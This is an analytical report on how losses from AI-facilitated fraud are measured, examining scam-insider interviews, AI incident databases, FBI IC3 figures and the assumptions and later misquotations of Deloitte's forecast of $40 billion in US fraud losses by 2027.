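In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, in which a criminal builds an online relationship and then steers the victim into a fake investment. They found that scam organisations already use language models widely. This is probably the strongest evidence that AI-facilitated fraud is common, because insiders know whether their organisations use AI, and the finding doesn't depend on what victims noticed or what a detector caught. It also makes Chainalysis's comparison harder to interpret, because many of the scams with no visible AI purchase may be using chatbots.

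Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of scam labour consists of systematised conversational tasks that organisations could readily automate. The figure measures how much of the work AI could take over, not how many scams involve AI or what share of losses it causes. If a language model now writes messages that a worker used to type from a script, the fraud is AI-facilitated, but AI may have added little to the losses.

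Gressel and colleagues also tested popular safety filters on romance-baiting dialogues, and the filters detected none. Counts of AI misuse that rely on such filters would miss this kind of scam.

### Incident databases

Researchers who want cases instead of percentages often use public databases of AI incidents, which draw mainly on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a rising count in such a database conflates how readily people report incidents, how many people are exposed to the AI system, and how often exposure leads to harm. In their main example, they estimate that harmful chatbot responses to people seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while conversations of that kind tripled, so harmful responses per conversation fell.

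News-based databases also favour dramatic events. The deepfake video conference in Hong Kong cost a company about $26 million (often given as $25 million), nearly as much as the $30 million in all 135 AI-related business email compromise complaints that the FBI received for 2025. If a database includes the Hong Kong case, its yearly total will probably fall steeply the year after, even if ordinary fraud doesn't. Duplicate entries can distort the totals further. Mengesha and colleagues found many in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a second entry for the Hong Kong call would add another $26 million.

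Some entries report statistics rather than incidents. OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023) records Onfido's 31-fold increase as an AI incident that caused financial harm, although Onfido counted attempts. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) attributes $14 billion in losses to AI-driven impersonation. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official view.

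The $14 billion is Chainalysis's total for all crypto scams it had identified for 2025, whether or not they involved AI. Burns Koven expected the total to pass $17 billion as the company traced more of that year's scams. She reported 1,400% growth in impersonation tactics, but said high-yield investment schemes and romance baiting were still the dominant categories. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) presents the $17 billion in its introduction as the amount lost to "AI-enabled impersonation scams". The paper's findings come from 102,054 consumer reports and don't depend on that figure, but readers could now cite an academic paper for a total for AI-enabled scams that Chainalysis never published.

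### A trend that nobody can classify

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on deepfake investment scams, asking how many US residents exposed to these scams lost money in 2024 and in 2025. When exposure is rising, they call the trend "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling.

To measure harm, they had a language model search the AI Incident Database, which is separate from the OECD's. It found 13 matching entries for 2024, covering between 13 and 1,101 victims, and 21 for 2025, covering between 23 and 970,166. The top of the 2025 range is about 42,000 times the bottom, so those entries are almost useless for estimating the number of victims.

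Mengesha and colleagues then looked at the FBI's figures for all investment fraud. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and losses from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Most of the complaints were about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with synthetic media. These rose from about 42,000 to 62,000. Using an estimate that 4.8% of fraud victims complain, they multiplied the cryptocurrency complaints by about 20 to get 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. They concede that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. The 4.8% estimate is also doubtful, because it comes from surveys of mostly small frauds. Mengesha and colleagues rated their confidence as low but judged that harm was probably rising.

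Exposure was even harder to measure. They wanted the number of fraudulent investment pitches that Americans receive, including the failures, but no source has it. About 249 million US adults use the internet, but that number has been stable and doesn't show how many deepfakes reach them. They used security companies' counts instead, which showed a fourfold increase in deepfakes detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024, a 1,300% increase in deepfake attempts at contact centres from 2024 to 2025, and a 300% increase in face-swap attacks between 2023 and 2025. They judged, again with low confidence, that exposure was probably rising too.

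The result was "unclassifiable". Complaints grew about 1.5-fold. If exposure grew fourfold, harm per exposure fell by more than 60%, but if exposure grew by only a fifth, harm per exposure rose by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that exposure was growing faster than complaints, perhaps because people are learning to recognise these scams. That guess depends heavily on detection counts. If the companies' detectors improved during those years, measured exposure would have risen faster than real exposure, and people would appear to be getting better at avoiding deepfakes even if they weren't.

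## Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion by 2027

Neither victims' complaints nor companies' data give a total for losses to AI-facilitated fraud, so journalists and companies often cite a forecast instead. In May 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, "could enable fraud losses to reach" $40 billion in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. As worded, the forecast covers all fraud losses, including those from fraud that doesn't involve AI.

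### How Deloitte made the forecast

Deloitte began with the 26 types of crime that IC3 tracked at the time. It gave each type a "generative AI fraud risk" score, then assigned growth rates up to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of generative AI adoption. It says it relied on historical trends and its own fraud and risk specialists. The 2027 total is presumably the sum of the projected losses for all 26 types.

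Deloitte's article doesn't give the scores, the growth rates or the rule for turning a score into a rate, so nobody outside the firm can rerun the forecast. The text also gives no figure for what losses would be without generative AI. The chart in the Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, lists a series "excluding" generative AI fraud beside the three scenarios, but the text doesn't explain how Deloitte separated the two.

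The article also mentions the Hong Kong video-call fraud and the 700% rise in fintech deepfakes, but the method note lists neither as an input. The forecast seems to depend mostly on the specialists' judgement. The specialists may well know more about fraud than most people, but they work for a firm that sells fraud services, and the article urges banks to spend more on fighting fraud.

### The highest of three scenarios

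Deloitte's text doesn't say which scenario gives $40 billion. *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* (Biometric Update) puts the conservative scenario at about $22 billion, and *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts* (Richardson, 2024) puts the base case at $30 billion. That leaves the aggressive scenario for the $40 billion, which fits the article's closing statement that fraud could cost "as much as" that. Deloitte's press release (2024) gave the $40 billion without mentioning any scenarios.

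| Scenario | Losses in 2027 | Yearly growth from 2023 | Yearly growth needed after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about $22 billion | 16% | 3% |
| Base | $30 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Aggressive | $40 billion | 34% | 38% |

The growth rates in the table are calculated from the totals, and the last column starts from the $20.877 billion that IC3 recorded for 2025. Deloitte gives a rate of 32% for the $40 billion forecast, but $12.3 billion growing at 32% a year reaches only $37.3 billion in 2027. Reaching $40 billion requires growth of about 34% a year. The $2.7 billion difference is minor for a forecast of this kind, but it is three times the AI-related losses that IC3 recorded for 2025.

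Deloitte's forecast is $18 billion higher with aggressive adoption of AI than with conservative adoption. So even on Deloitte's assumptions, more than half of the $40 billion would still be lost to fraud if criminals were slow to adopt AI.

### What the $12.3 billion counts

The $12.3 billion baseline covers nearly all the internet crime losses that IC3 recorded for 2023, which came to $12.5 billion, so it cannot be a count of AI fraud. Deloitte's figure almost certainly comes from the FBI's table for that year, where the 26 crime types add up to $12.35 billion.

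Some of those losses aren't from fraud, including $534 million from data breaches, $60 million from ransomware and $14 million from threats of violence. For 2025, the FBI classes $17.7 billion, or 85% of all losses, as cyber-enabled fraud.

The baseline also includes only reported losses, so Americans may already have been losing more than $40 billion a year when Deloitte made its forecast. The $40 billion is best read as a forecast of what IC3 will record for 2027, and is not comparable with estimates that correct for under-reporting, such as Gallup's $68 billion.

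### How it became "$40 billion of AI fraud"

Deloitte said that AI could enable losses to reach $40 billion, which is easy to misread as saying that AI fraud will cost $40 billion. Estrada (2024) in Fortune and the text of Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* repeated the original wording, but Tech Brew's headline attributes the losses to AI scammers. Biometric Update's headline attributes up to $40 billion to "generative AI-powered fraud", and AI Magazine (2025) likewise gives $40 billion as the possible cost of fraud "enabled by gen AI".

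Quartz made a different mistake by describing the $40 billion as "U.S. banking losses from fraud". People and businesses other than banks suffered most of the losses in IC3's data.

Other writers changed the baseline too. Richardson describes fraud "from generative AI" as rising from $12.3 billion in 2023. *Deepfake Fraud Could Cost U.S. $40B by 2027, Deloitte Warns*, published by AI CERTs, a company that promotes its own AI security certification, lists "$12.3B lost to Deepfake Fraud in 2023". For that to be true, deepfakes would have to account for almost all the losses reported to IC3 that year. The same page describes Deloitte running Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs, but Deloitte's method note mentions no simulations.

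Deloitte's own staff have made the same change. The Korean edition forecasts losses from "generative AI-based" fraud, again starting at $12.3 billion. *Trust under Pressure* (Deloitte, 2026), slides for a German webcast in July, includes a chart of US "GenAI-enabled fraud losses" that shows $12 billion for 2023. An earlier US blog post (Deloitte, 2024) stayed closer to the original meaning, predicting that generative AI could substantially increase fraud losses.

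The German slides cite the 2024 article and repeat its $40 billion forecast unchanged, although the FBI had by then published its totals for 2024 and 2025. The slides give yearly values of $12 billion, $16 billion, $21 billion, $28 billion and $40 billion. The first four fit growth of 32% a year, but at that rate the last would be $37 billion.

### Is the forecast on course?

Deloitte's forecast has been fairly accurate so far if it is read as covering all IC3 losses. IC3 recorded $16.6 billion for 2024 and $20.877 billion for 2025, close to the $16 billion and $21 billion on the German slides. To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by about 38% a year, faster than the 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. At 26% a year, the 2027 total would be about $33 billion, which is above Deloitte's base case and well below its aggressive one.

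Deloitte's $40 billion is far too high as a forecast of losses that victims connect with AI. IC3's $893 million for 2025 would have to grow nearly sevenfold in each of the next two years to reach it. Complaints miss any AI that victims don't notice, so they don't rule out a very high total for 2027, but they don't support one either. A version of the forecast that starts with $12.3 billion of AI fraud in 2023 uses the wrong starting figure.

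### The forecast for email fraud

Deloitte also made a more detailed prediction about business email compromise, which has been inaccurate so far. The firm said this type of fraud may be especially vulnerable to generative AI because criminals could target many victims at once with the same or fewer resources. It estimated that losses from "generative AI email fraud" could total about $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario.

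IC3 recorded losses to business email compromise of $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Losses grew 3% in two years, but reaching $11.5 billion in 2027 at a steady rate would have required growth of about 41% a year. They would now have to almost double in 2026 and again in 2027. Deloitte may have meant to include other email fraud, but adding all the losses IC3 recorded under phishing and spoofing brings the 2025 total only to $3.26 billion. Business email compromise complaints that mention AI account for just $30 million.

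Two years of nearly flat losses are evidence against the aggressive scenario for email. However, a few very large cases could still change the total, some companies may never report their losses, and better filters and payment checks may have cancelled out an advantage that AI gave to criminals.

They also complicate the apparent success of the main forecast. The total has grown about as fast as Deloitte expected, but business email compromise, the article's main example, accounts for only $0.1 billion of the roughly $8 billion by which yearly losses in the FBI's table grew between 2023 and 2025. Investment fraud accounts for $4.1 billion and tech and customer support fraud for $1.2 billion. If losses from business email compromise stay at around $3 billion, all other losses will have to grow by about 44% a year to bring the 2027 total to $40 billion.

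SecurityBrief UK's *AI-powered fraud could cost firms USD $11.5 billion by 2027* (2025) presents the email estimate as a possible global loss, although Deloitte derived it from a US forecast.

### Would $40 billion show that AI was responsible?

Even if IC3 records $40 billion in losses for 2027, Deloitte's explanation for the growth could still be wrong, because losses were growing very fast before generative AI was in wide use.

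| Year | IC3 losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, too late to have had much effect on that year's losses. Criminals had some AI tools before then. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a $35 million theft in 2021 in which fraudsters in the United Arab Emirates used an AI-generated voice to deceive a bank manager. But such cases can hardly explain why losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and losses have grown more slowly since then.

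A forecast based only on past growth, without considering generative AI, could also have produced a number like Deloitte's. Extending the average growth rate from 2020 to 2023 gives about $54 billion for 2027, while extending the 21% growth of 2023 gives about $27 billion. Deloitte's $40 billion is near the middle of that range, so losses reaching it would do little to separate the effect of AI from the existing trend.

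The best reply is that the trend might not have continued without AI. Growth had dropped to 21% in 2023, and growth of a quarter or a third each year is usually hard to sustain as the total gets larger. Yearly losses rose by $2.2 billion in 2023, then by more than $4 billion in each of 2024 and 2025. Generative AI may have let criminals keep expanding after they had run short of workers or easy victims. This is plausible and fits the timing, but a rise in cryptocurrency fraud or a greater willingness to report would fit it too.

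The estimate of how much AI added to recorded losses in 2025 depends almost entirely on how fast losses would have grown without it, and nobody has good grounds for choosing among the rates used here. If losses would have grown by 15% a year after 2023, AI added about $4.3 billion. At 25%, it added about $1.3 billion. At 30%, the figure is slightly below zero, which would mean that AI had reduced recorded losses, perhaps by helping banks stop fraud.

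The United Kingdom provides a rough check. Jagtiani and colleagues report that losses there to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves, fell by 2% in 2024 to just over £450 million. The number of cases fell by 20%, to its lowest level since 2021. British criminals could use much the same AI tools as American ones, so the tools don't make rising losses inevitable. Jagtiani and colleagues link the fall to sustained investment in real-time detection and in ways to interrupt suspicious payments. AI may still have had an effect, since losses might have fallen further without it.

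### Deloitte's later forecast for authorised payments

Deloitte has since separately forecast that losses from authorised push payment fraud in the United States will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028 in its baseline scenario, and to as much as $18.2 billion in an aggressive one. This forecast uses FTC data instead of IC3 data, and covers only the 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories that Deloitte considers most vulnerable to this kind of payment. It therefore doesn't update the $40 billion forecast, and the two can't be added together.

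The newer forecast is much more cautious. Its baseline implies growth of about 16% a year and its aggressive scenario about 22%, both below the 25% in the base case of the 2024 forecast. Deloitte also leads with the baseline this time. Both scenarios assume that growth will slow markedly. Deloitte estimates that losses to this type of investment fraud grew more than 14-fold between 2020 and 2024, to $4.6 billion, and that losses to imposter scams grew by 27% a year, to $2.5 billion.

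One year later, the forecast may already be too low. Losses from all fraud reported to the FTC grew by about 25% in 2025. If losses from authorised payments grew at the same rate, they reached about $10.4 billion, compared with $9.6 billion in the baseline scenario and $10.1 billion in the aggressive one.

Deloitte expects generative AI to fuel the growth, citing its own 2024 article. In its aggressive scenario, AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences, adding $3.3 billion to the baseline for 2028. The $3.3 billion doesn't cover all losses due to AI, because the baseline also includes fraud in which criminals use AI.
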